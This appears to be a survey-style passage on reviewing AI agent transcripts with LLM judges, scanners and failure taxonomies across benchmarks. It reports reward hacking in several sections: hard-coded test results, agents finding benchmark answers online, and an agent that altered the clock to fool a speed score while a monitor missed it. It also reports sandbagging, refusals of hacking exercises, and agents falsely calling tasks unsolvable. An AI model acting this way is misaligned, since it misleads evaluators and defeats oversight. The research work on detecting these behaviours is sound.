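*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) therefore gave judges access to the environment. The benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the state it had left behind, which the judge could inspect with tools. For the search tasks, the judge could search the web. The table shows F1 scores without and with this access.

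| Tasks | GPT-5-mini | Gain | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 → 65.9 | 5.1 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 8.8 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 → 75.7 | 7.3 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 19.2 |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 7.1 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 12.3 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 1.8 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 6.4 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 | 31.2 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 24.8 |
| Word | 48.4 → 72.2 | 23.8 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 8.9 |
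| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 | 17.5 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 9.6 |

Access helped in every row, but the size of the gain varied widely. Both models gained most on PowerPoint and least on databases, possibly because database commands already show what they change, while a list of clicks in PowerPoint hardly shows what the slide looks like afterwards. The order of the other rows differs between the two models, and some rows have little data (Word has only 24 runs).

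About half of the database runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 score of about 67. GPT-5-mini scored only 67.3, even with access. The scores for broad search partly measure a judge's agreement with other models, because the labels are majority votes by six language models.

A stronger model can make up for some of the missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without any access, compared with 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and 77.3 for DeepSeek with access. On PowerPoint, where access helped most, Gemini without access did about as well as GPT-5-mini with it. The record of the run must therefore contain more evidence than GPT-5-mini could use.

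The best way to show the judge the screen also depended on the program. Shi and colleagues found that screenshots alone worked best for Word, while Excel needed both screenshots and the accessibility tree. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both together.

### Judging single steps

A judge can also grade each step of a run, which helps locate errors. *AgentProcessBench*, from March 2026, has human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

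The table shows how often two judges, both using extended reasoning, gave a step the same label as the experts and how often they identified the first wrong step of a run. The second measure also counts a judge as correct if neither it nor the experts found an error in the run.

| Source of runs | Average steps when successful / failed | Steps: Gemini 3 Flash | Steps: GPT-5.2 | First error: Gemini 3 Flash | First error: GPT-5.2 |
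|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.7 / 5.2 | 75.8% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| GAIA | 4.0 / 7.8 | 79.7% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
| BFCL | 11.5 / 9.6 | 81.8% | 64.9% | 64.0% | 44.4% |
| τ²-bench | 12.6 / 15.8 | 83.4% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 53.6% |

GPT-5.2 was slightly better than Gemini at finding the first error on HotpotQA but almost 20 points worse on BFCL. A team that compared the two only on short question-answering runs could easily pick the less accurate judge for function calling.

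Both judges found the first error most often on HotpotQA, where runs are shortest. Length is a plausible cause, because longer runs offer more steps to choose from, but the measure is also easier on HotpotQA because many of its runs contain no error. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, labelled only 44.3 percent of HotpotQA steps correctly but scored 58.4 percent on first errors there, compared with 23.6 percent on BFCL.

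Step accuracy isn't directly comparable between benchmarks. Roughly three quarters of the steps on BFCL are correct, compared with well under half on GAIA, so a judge that labelled every step +1 (correct) would score far higher on BFCL. Gemini's 79.7 percent on GAIA is therefore more impressive than its 81.8 percent on BFCL. The two judges that *AgentProcessBench* examines most closely both overuse the +1 label and have the most trouble with steps that should be labelled 0.

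The annotators could see labels from three language models while they worked, which may have influenced them. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, they agreed with the original annotators on 84 percent of steps. Two annotators in the main study had agreed with each other on 89 percent of steps, so any influence was probably small.

The newest judges are accurate on much longer runs, at least on some questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides 305 Linux desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, people and judges recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The judge received the whole run at once, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. In 94.1 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly determined whether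 the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6 percent for an independent human reviewer.

The same judge was much weaker on two of the other questions. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
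| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered "not feasible" less often than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. People gave that answer in 15.3 percent of cases, compared with 9.7 percent for the model without extended reasoning and 5.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can be hard to tell an impossible subgoal from one whose solution the agent hasn't found yet, such as a menu option hidden in a submenu. A judge that reliably recognises completed subgoals could therefore still be a poor guide to whether agents give up on impossible tasks soon enough.

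## What can be reused in transcript review tools and what must be checked again

Evaluators usually run LLM judges and scanners inside larger tools that also store, search and display trajectories. A team that moves to a new benchmark can keep nearly all of this software. But the team has to check again whether the questions it gives the judges and scanners still mean the same thing on the new benchmark, and how often the answers are wrong.

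### The steps of a review

The guide by Dubois and colleagues divides a review into seven steps, from stating its purpose to using the results. Its running example starts with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. The example leads to the refusal scanner described earlier.

The first thing to check when reusing a scanner is its purpose, which determines which errors matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Such cases are rare enough to check by hand, so the scanner mainly has to avoid missing any. An evaluator estimating how much a behaviour lowers the success rate needs a scanner that rarely misses the behaviour and rarely flags it by mistake. A scanner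 good enough for the first purpose may be unfit for the second, even on the same benchmark.

General software can do most of the log preparation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* imports records from Claude Code, LangSmith and several other sources, and can filter them by benchmark. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs with one line of code. That line would run anywhere, but if a harness marks runs that hit a time limit as incomplete, it deletes many of the runs in which the agent got stuck.

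Scout's function for turning a transcript into text leaves out system messages by default. These contain the standing instructions that a harness gives the model before the task. On a customer-service benchmark, they may include the company's policy, and without it a scanner can't check whether the agent broke a rule.

The guide recommends including unusual runs in the sample to be read, such as successes with suspiciously few steps. Any tool can sort runs by length, but what counts as few steps depends on the task. Successful runs on HotpotQA average fewer than three steps, while a hacking exercise solved in three would be worth checking. The guide also lists signals to look for, grouped by whether they apply to all AI systems, only to agents or only to chatbots, but not by task family. For example, the list for agents includes "command not found" messages, which only agents with a command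 line can produce.

Writing and validating a scanner depend most on the task. Running it depends mostly on software, since Scout processes transcripts in parallel and can resume an interrupted scan. Longer transcripts cost more to scan and may also make the scanner less accurate. How quickly accuracy falls with length is an open question, according to Dubois and colleagues, so a scanner validated on short runs needs another check before use on long ones.

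Kirgis and colleagues advise interpreting results by first comparing how often the behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs. If a scanner for mistakes flags more successes than failures, its definition may be wrong. This check needs no new human labels if the benchmark already has outcome labels, but it isn't conclusive, because loops really were more common in successful web runs in Cho and colleagues' data.

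### One scanner question in two environments

Scout's documentation includes an example scanner for hacking exercises that uses a language model to check whether the transcript shows "environment misconfiguration" that prevented the agent from completing its task. A second version also gives the model the context that the agent is "solving a cybersecurity challenge".

Only that last phrase ties the scanner to hacking, so someone could replace it with "shopping on a website" and run the scanner right away. But neither version defines misconfiguration, so the scanner's model has to infer what counts. In a hacking exercise, a target server that never started is a fault, while a refused connection or a locked file may be part of the puzzle. A sold-out product may likewise be part of a web shop test, but a checkout button that does nothing is a fault.

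A question for a web-shopping task might read:

> The transcript shows an agent shopping on a test website. Did a fault in the website or browser stop the agent from completing the order? Count pages that fail to load, buttons that do nothing, CAPTCHAs, and products named in the task but missing from the catalogue. Do not count a payment that failed because the agent entered the wrong details, or a sold-out product if the task includes instructions for that case.

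The scanner then also needs the shopping instructions to apply the last exception, and it may need screenshots to recognise a button that does nothing.

Scanners that match fixed text can fail less visibly. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists a ready-made scanner for calls to unavailable commands. If an agent only clicks and types on a shopping website, a search for "command not found" would find no errors, however broken the site was. Someone who compared this count with the count from a command-line benchmark would conclude that the shopping benchmark had the better environment.

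### What the validation labels cover

Dubois and colleagues' labelled sample covered several generations of models, but the database they describe contains only hacking exercises. One researcher labelled the sample, which the team considered sufficient because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The scanner chose the correct category out of four 99.0 percent of the time.

While reviewing these results, they noticed that some models abandoned an exercise and claimed it was unsolvable or that its software was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the validation set again. Because that set had helped shape the new definition, it was no longer an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on labelled runs that weren't used to refine the questions.

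The new definition also assumes that every exercise has a solution. Some subgoals in OSWorld-Pro's desktop tasks are impossible, so a scanner using this definition could mistake an agent's correct judgement for a refusal.

Scout automatically compares a scanner's answers with human labels, so a validation is easy to repeat, but people still have to label transcripts from the new benchmark. The guide recommends sampling from every category, including runs the scanner did not flag. Without those runs, reviewers won't find out what the scanner misses on the new benchmark.

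### Refusing and giving up in hacking exercises

In the full version of its case study, UK AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. The models came from two unnamed developers, so the study calls them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Wrong submissions carried no penalty.

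The researchers read a sample of failed runs, then counted messages, tool calls and reasoning tokens in all 6,390. They also searched for fixed phrases and had GPT-4.1 check some runs for statements such as "the task can't be solved".

Model B4 refused outright in about 30 percent of its runs. These runs were around 800 messages long, and 95 percent of the agent's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B5 used a similar phrase in 10 percent of its runs, and 31 percent contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

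Other models tried the exercise and then gave up. In a sample of failed runs on ten exercises, 20 to 60 percent of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest models, A4 and B5, almost never did this.

The harness instructed the models to call a tool in every message. A2, A3 and A4 nearly always did, while B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75 percent of their messages. For two agents the figure was below 50 percent, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. B4 also complied almost perfectly because its refusals were tool calls, so a team that checked only tool use would have found nothing wrong with it.

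Run length revealed B4's refusals only because the harness allowed unlimited submissions. On a benchmark where the first submission ends the run, the same refusals would produce some of the shortest runs.

The table compares what several of these checks detect in the hacking exercises with what they would detect on a customer-service benchmark such as τ-bench.

| Observation | Hacking exercise | Customer service |
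|---|---|---|
| The agent says it can't help | It refuses the exercise | It may be correctly following company policy |
| The agent asks for more information | It has probably given up | It may need the customer's booking number |
| A message contains no tool call | It ignores the harness's instructions | It is talking to the customer |
| The agent hardly uses reasoning despite a high setting | The setting may not be working | The setting may not be working |

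The software can count all four on either benchmark, but only the last means the same thing on both. In the hacking study, that check showed that A3 and A4 used few reasoning tokens although the researchers had set reasoning to "high".

UK AISI's LLM scans are especially vulnerable to such changes in meaning because they read one message at a time. Without the surrounding conversation, a request for a booking number and a request for help with an exercise may look alike. The researchers first tried scanning whole transcripts but found single messages more reliable. They validated the scans only by spot checks. Scanning ten failed runs from each of the nine models for one statement cost about £30.

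### Finding a fault and fixing it

Transluce, which makes Docent, used it to examine runs on InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess cyber risk. Docent's analysis showed that the agent was calling software packages that the environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6 to 78 percent.

The fix is specific to InterCode. Another benchmark may already have those packages or may not need them, so there is no reason to expect a nine-point gain elsewhere. The method for finding such fixes is much more general. Reviewers read the failures, group those with similar causes, change the environment and run the agent again.

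Docent's newer tools keep the general parts of a review fairly separate from the parts specific to the user's data. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a format in which fixed database queries select and group the runs, and a language model then reads them to answer the user's question. Transluce suggests comparing failed runs with successful runs on the same task, which keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for causes of failure. It also advises users to define exactly what "failure" means in their own data.

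Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to find faulty tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5 percent of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then gave LLM judges the instructions, transcript and official answer for each run, but not the score, and had them assess whether the run deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

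Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the share of tasks that agents could be expected to solve five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, averaged over 13 models.

These averages imply that agents reached that level of consistency on the removed tasks only about 1.6 percent of the time. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail would have nearly doubled the average, so the increase is not evidence that the tasks were faulty. The evidence that they were faulty comes from the manual check and from another group that had independently found many of the same problems.

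A team could repeat this search on any benchmark that has official answers and results from several models, but the faults would be different. Because the search starts from tasks with low success rates, it would mostly find tasks on which correct runs are scored as failures. To find tasks that accept wrong answers, the team would have to read suspicious successes.

### Six review questions on three benchmarks

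The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent to apply the same general questions to 1,634 transcripts from different task families, namely AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing research papers). The questions covered broken instructions, failed tool calls, self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

These categories applied to all three benchmarks, but they covered different behaviors. On AssistantBench, shortcuts included eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. A scanner developed using only shortcuts from AssistantBench would probably look for suspicious web searches and miss the hard-coded results.

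*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked Docent's answers by reading a sample of the runs it had flagged. Like Pisupati and colleagues' review of flagged steps, this check can't show how many cases were missed, or whether Docent missed more on one benchmark than on another. If a behaviour appears more common on one benchmark, that could be partly because Docent detected it better there.

Obstacles such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file appeared in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. Some of those tasks might have failed anyway. Transluce could measure the effect of InterCode's missing packages because it installed them and ran the agent again.

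Log analysis showed that the example conversations in τ-bench's official few-shot harness included actual benchmark tasks. This was the leaderboard's clearest finding, and it required no comparison between benchmarks. The researchers excluded the runs that used this harness from the results, although they had already paid for them. Searching a harness's prompts for test tasks is worthwhile on any benchmark, but each search needs that benchmark's own tasks.

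### Choosing which trajectories to read

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to choose which runs people should read. Some rules detect signs of misunderstanding, stagnation, satisfaction, or a customer wanting to quit in the conversation. Others detect failed actions and repeated tool calls.

They drew 100 runs from τ-bench using these rules, 100 at random, and 100 from runs with at least ten user messages. Three annotators judged whether each run contained enough evidence to suggest an improvement to the agent, without knowing how the run had been chosen. The table shows the percentage of runs that at least two annotators considered informative.

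| Runs | Random | Ten or more user messages | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Failed | 75.7 | 84.3 | 96.2 |
| Successful | 41.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Retail tasks only | 35 | 66 | 78 |

The signals clearly beat random selection, but their overall lead over the simple message count could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The signals do somewhat better when the comparison adjusts for the number of failed runs in each sample. Failed runs are more often informative, and the message count picked 70 of them while the signals picked 52. If each sample had the same share of failures as the random one, 77.6 percent of the runs picked by the signals would be informative, compared with 62.7 percent of those picked by the message count.

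The benefit of careful selection depended on the domain. On airline tasks, it gained little because 86 to 96 percent of runs were informative under every method. On retail tasks, it more than doubled the yield of informative runs compared with random selection.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two domains with simulated customers, and that their rules can't detect a smooth conversation in which the agent gets the facts wrong. The annotators agreed only moderately on which runs were informative (0.48 on a chance-corrected scale). Although the rules are meant to find good examples as well as problems, only two of the 82 informative runs were chosen as examples of success.

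The rules for repeated or failed tool calls should be easy to reuse on other task families. The rules for misunderstanding, quitting and satisfaction search the user's messages, but a coding agent often works without a user. UK AISI's hacking harness inserts an automatic user message telling the model to continue when it doesn't call a tool. The rules for repetition might wrongly flag several of these messages as a sign that the conversation is stuck.

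A sample chosen this way also gives a poor estimate of how common something is. Failures made up 52 percent of the signal-based sample but 37 percent of the random one. A team that wants both interesting runs and an estimate of the failure rate needs a random sample as well.

### Detecting the same behaviour in different task families

The MALT dataset covers a much wider range of tasks. It comes from METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, grouped into 86 families. Its main labels concern reward hacking, where an agent gets around the rules of a task to score well, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly.

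METR's monitors are language models that read a transcript in chunks and give each run a suspicion score. Every chunk begins with the run's first five messages, so the monitor always has the task description. This method can be reused with a new harness if that harness also puts the instructions in those messages.

On the runs that people had reviewed, the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, they caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. A sandbagging monitor validated on transcripts that include reasoning therefore needs to be tested again before a team uses it with a harness that doesn't record reasoning.

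These results combine all the task families, so they don't show whether a monitor works equally well on each. The dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, slightly more than one per family on average, so detection can't be measured separately for most families. METR found many of these examples by looking for anomalous scores, which some tasks are more likely to produce than others. Part of the AUROC could therefore come from recognising tasks where cheating is more likely.

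The sandbagging examples span many tasks, but almost all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had instructed to underperform. Another model then removed mentions of those instructions from Claude's reasoning. The examples are therefore poor evidence about other models, or about agents that hide their intentions better.

One of METR's missed cases shows that cheating can depend closely on what a task measures. The agent had to make a program faster, and it changed the clock so that the scoring program would record a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Speed doesn't affect the score on AssistantBench, so an agent would have no reason to do this there, and testing a monitor on that benchmark would not expose the weakness.

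## How review criteria come to fit one family of tasks

People usually write review criteria while reading transcripts from one benchmark. They notice a problem, define it, and adjust the definition when it leads to a wrong judgment on a later transcript. This makes the criteria more accurate on that benchmark, but it can also make them depend on details that other tasks don't share.

### Graders change their criteria as they read

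In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners write criteria for a task much simpler than reviewing agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and each participant had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for its answers. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, collected the participant's ratings of some answers as good or bad, and kept the checks that best matched those ratings.

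At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most items were.

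The relaxed rule partly describes what GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to do, so it may be too lenient for a better model. Shankar and colleagues expect criteria to drift again whenever the model or prompt changes. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the answers they saw. A study of nine people in single sessions can't test that prediction.

Drift also makes the labels inconsistent, because grades given before and after a change follow different rules. A judge that applies the final rule perfectly won't match some of the early grades. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

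Some later projects try to set the criteria early. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people label a sample with the same rubric, an LLM judge labels it too, and the researchers freeze the judge's prompt only after comparing the results. The system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) writes task-specific criteria from the user's request before any scoring, so the run can't influence them.

Other projects let the criteria change. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that lets annotators write their own codebook, starting from categories that a model suggests after reading a sample of their runs. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which derives failure categories from an agent's runs and revises them as the agent changes. In one experiment, an automated search repeatedly rewrote an agent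 that solved olympiad problems. By the 92nd iteration, 12 of the 28 categories in use midway no longer occurred, so a fixed list would have gone out of date even though the benchmark stayed the same.

### Testing criteria on the runs that shaped them

A criterion written to describe certain transcripts will fit those transcripts. If a reviewer reads 20 failed runs and sees that the agent edited a configuration file in five of them, a criterion about editing configuration files will catch those five. The reviewer can only tell whether such edits are related to failure by checking other runs.

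Revising the wording of criteria against a set of labels causes a similar problem. Each revision removes some disagreements, including those that come from the annotators' own mistakes, so measured agreement can keep rising after the criteria have stopped improving. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), agreement between people and the paper's LLM judges averaged 0.735 on the development set and 0.672 on the test set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also agreed slightly less with each other on the test set, so harder transcripts may explain part of the drop. Both sets come from the GAIA benchmark, so the comparison doesn't cover other kinds of task.

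A team can also revise criteria until judges agree. AdaMAST has four language models apply a draft list of categories to five runs. If their agreement is below 0.75, it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that categories can pass this check and still be wrong, because it only tests whether the models apply them consistently.

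Testing many candidate criteria also lets some pass by chance. If someone tests 40 useless criteria at the 5 percent level, about two will pass, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent. A report that lists only the criteria that passed makes them look well supported.

A small validation set makes it easier for a rubric to be chosen because of luck. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a rubric using cases the judge got wrong, then keeps the version that agrees best with validation labels. About 15 percent of the trajectories were for validation, or at most 24 of the 160 from the shopping benchmark WebShop. A rubric that is right 80 percent of the time could easily score from 64 to 96 percent on 24 runs. The final test used tasks that played no part in writing the rubric,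 so a lucky choice would not inflate the reported result, but those tasks came from the same two benchmarks.

Trying many candidates does less harm when they differ in only a few numbers. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) score software repair runs with a weighted sum of four measures. They tried weights in steps of 0.05, which allows up to 1,771 combinations, and kept the one that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278. The AUROC was 0.755 on the pilot runs and 0.766 on 1,815 others, so there was no sign of overfitting. All the experiments used one harness, OpenHands.

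### Criteria that need something other tasks lack

AgentLens is also hard to move to other tasks, in its case because it requires at least five passing runs of every task it reviews. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, then merges a task's passing runs into a graph in which shared steps form one path and different solutions branch off. A new run scores well if it visits many of the same steps in a sensible order and moves from exploring to editing to checking without many retries.

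Only 47 of 60 tasks had enough passing runs. Agents passed 63 percent of the runs on those tasks, compared with 32 percent of the remaining runs, so the method is least often usable on hard tasks. It can't be used on a task that no agent has solved.

The score also depends on which successful runs are in the graph. For one task, Sahoo and colleagues found that the choice of runs accounted for 64 percent of the variance in scores, and the order of merging accounted for the rest. AgentLens rated 122 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", meaning they succeeded through a poor process, but it also classified 15 of these as valid solutions that took a different approach.

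Using AgentLens with another harness may require new rules for recognising commands. Another task family may also need new stages, because an agent that answers a question by searching the web has nothing to implement.

The questions that Kim and colleagues ask about failed repairs depend on a reference patch. Their method, TRAJEVAL, lists the files and functions that the correct patch changed, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. It then computes three shares of this list, for example

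read recall = listed functions that the agent saw / all listed functions.

The other two are the share of listed files that the agent opened and the share of listed functions that it edited. TRAJEVAL classifies a failure by the first of the three stages where the share is below one half. If no share is below one half, the agent edited the right functions but wrote the wrong code.

An agent that correctly fixes the bug somewhere else gets low recall. Kim and colleagues argue that such fixes are uncommon. For 93.7 percent of the 350 bugs that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions, though they point out that these are the easier bugs.

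Even when reference patches are available, a finding made with TRAJEVAL may not carry over. PolyBench Verified also consists of software repair tasks, but covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. The table shows the percentage of failed SWE-agent runs in each class.

| Reason for failure | GPT-5, SWE-bench | GPT-5, PolyBench | Seven models, SWE-bench | Seven models, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
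| Did not open the right files | 6.7 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 47.0 |
| Did not read the right functions | 4.3 | 41.3 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Edited the wrong functions | 20.9 | 8.7 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| Edited the right functions wrongly | 68.1 | 31.2 | 56.9 | 19.3 |

On PolyBench, 60 percent of GPT-5's failures happened because it didn't find or read the relevant code. A team that saw only the SWE-bench results would miss this and try to improve the code GPT-5 writes.

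Kim and colleagues also report that the largest group of wrong edits on both benchmarks is "coherence collapse", where an agent reaches the right code and then abandons or overwrites its progress. It makes up 39.7 percent of wrong edits on SWE-bench and 32.3 percent on PolyBench, but about 23 percent of all failures on SWE-bench and only 6 percent on PolyBench.

Agreement between parallel attempts might replace the reference patch. When Kim and colleagues used such agreement to give GPT-5 feedback during its runs, its success rate rose by 3.0 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.08). Other task families may need a different kind of reference. A customer-service benchmark, for example, may specify the correct final state of the database but not which records the agent should have read first.

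### MAST outside the systems it was built on

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, needs no reference solution. Published in 2025, it lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, grouped into problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. It draws on a study of seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six experts reached an agreement of 0.88 through repeated rounds of labelling that also produced the definitions, so new annotators working on a new system would probably agree less.

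The public dataset has 1,642 labelled runs, according to *ToMAS* (2026). These include software-writing runs by ChatDev and MetaGPT and maths runs by AG2. *ToMAS* turns MAST's coordination failures into a test of whether models understand what other agents know. It excluded AG2's maths runs as a "structural mismatch", so runs with the same kind of MAST label can still be too different to use in the same way.

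Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who made MAST, also used it to classify the failures of agents that handle IT incidents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried it on three failures by teams of agents that forecast prediction markets. MAST fitted two of them well, one in which the team suppressed a correct minority view and one in which later agents didn't check weak evidence from earlier ones. The third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, had no clean match. Three cases are too few to estimate how often MAST would fit.

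A more basic criticism is that MAST was made for agents that share a goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation. An agent that withholds useful information from a team with one goal has failed, but a seller's agent that withholds its lowest price is doing its job. Their own list of 20 failures therefore defines failure by the interests of whoever each agent represents. Reviewers need more than the conversation to apply this list. When an agent says it never received a document, for instance, they need the logs of its environment to tell a mistake from a lie.

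Cemri and colleagues, who include several of MAST's makers, argue that no list written in advance can cover every failure, because some failures depend on roles that exist only in a particular team and others on knowledge of the task. Their examples include a programming agent that commits to a greedy algorithm when the problem needs dynamic programming, and a science agent whose calculation is consistent but violates a physical law.

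AdaMAST was used to derive a separate list of failure categories for each of six domains. The overlap between two lists is the number of categories they share divided by the number of different categories in both lists together. The average overlap was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 16 categories with four in common. For general failures alone, such as looping or running out of context, the average rose to 0.50. Two lists for the same domain might not match perfectly either, so differences between domains may not explain all of the low overlap.

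### AutoTraceGT derives a codebook for each benchmark

AutoTraceGT, which Lu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), also derives categories from runs. It automates grounded theory, a method sociologists developed in the 1960s for building explanations from data instead of starting with a hypothesis.

One language-model agent reads a run and labels what happens in short phrases, each with a quotation as evidence. A second agent groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories and records how the categories are related. A third compares them with the existing codebook and decides whether to add, merge or split categories. The process stops when two rounds in a row add very few new categories, a point known as saturation. A final agent writes a theory of why runs succeed or fail.

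Once a codebook reaches saturation, more runs from the same collection would add little to it, but it may not cover other benchmarks. Codebooks that different models derived from one benchmark resembled each other more than codebooks from different benchmarks did. This is good evidence that the categories come from the runs and not just from the model's assumptions, but it also suggests that each codebook is specific to its benchmark.

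AutoTraceGT's codebooks covered 74 to 91 percent of the failure categories that experts had already written for three other benchmarks. They also covered 88 percent of the experts' explanations for individual runs on WebShop, 82 percent on the household simulation ALFWorld and 58 percent on GAIA. GAIA's questions vary widely, which may make them harder to cover with 17 categories.

Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to show how behaviours related to the outcome on each of three benchmarks. Positive numbers indicate failure.

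| Runs | Behaviour linked to success | Behaviour linked to failure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software repair) | Reproduces the bug after looking around (−1.82) | Uses a sweeping workaround (+4.10) |
| Go-Browse (websites) | Clicks a visible control (−2.59) | Clicks a control and finishes without checking (+3.28) |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Acts after getting consent and reconciling the records (−0.99) | Finds a payment error late and hands over to a human (+1.64) |

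These numbers probably overstate the links, because the codebooks came from the same collections of runs. When AutoTraceGT grouped behaviours into categories, it also tagged each category by whether its runs had succeeded. Lu and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

A better test used the codebooks to predict failure from partial runs in separate test sets. The table shows AUROC averaged over four language models. A model wrote the "quick codebook" after seeing a few example runs.

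| Runs | Model predicts directly | Quick codebook | AutoTraceGT codebook | Both codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.735 | 0.688 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| Go-Browse | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| τ-bench | 0.528 | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.674 |

AutoTraceGT beat the quick codebook with all four models on SWE-agent but did worse with all four on τ-bench. A team that had compared the two methods only on software repair would have chosen the worse one for customer service. GPT-5 reached 0.804 on SWE-agent by predicting directly, which was higher than with either codebook or both, so a strong model may not need a codebook on some tasks.

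Each benchmark had its own codebook and its own fitted predictor, so these results don't show how well the software repair codebook would work on customer service. The scores also compare runs of different tasks, and some categories may mainly indicate that a task is hard.

### Checking the work before finishing

Nearly all of these lists include the idea that agents should check their work before declaring a task done. Verification is one of MAST's three groups, and AdaMAST's categories for software repair include ignoring import or syntax errors during verification. The behaviour that AutoTraceGT links to failure on Go-Browse is finishing without a check. Checking before finishing was also the best single predictor of success for the command-line agents described earlier.

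What counts as a check depends on the task. After editing code, an agent can run the tests and try again if they fail. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the important check comes before the agent changes a booking, because it may not be able to undo the change. A scanner that looks for a check after the agent's last action would therefore flag a run in which the agent did everything right. An agent also needs to check what other agents tell it in the setting studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, who found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

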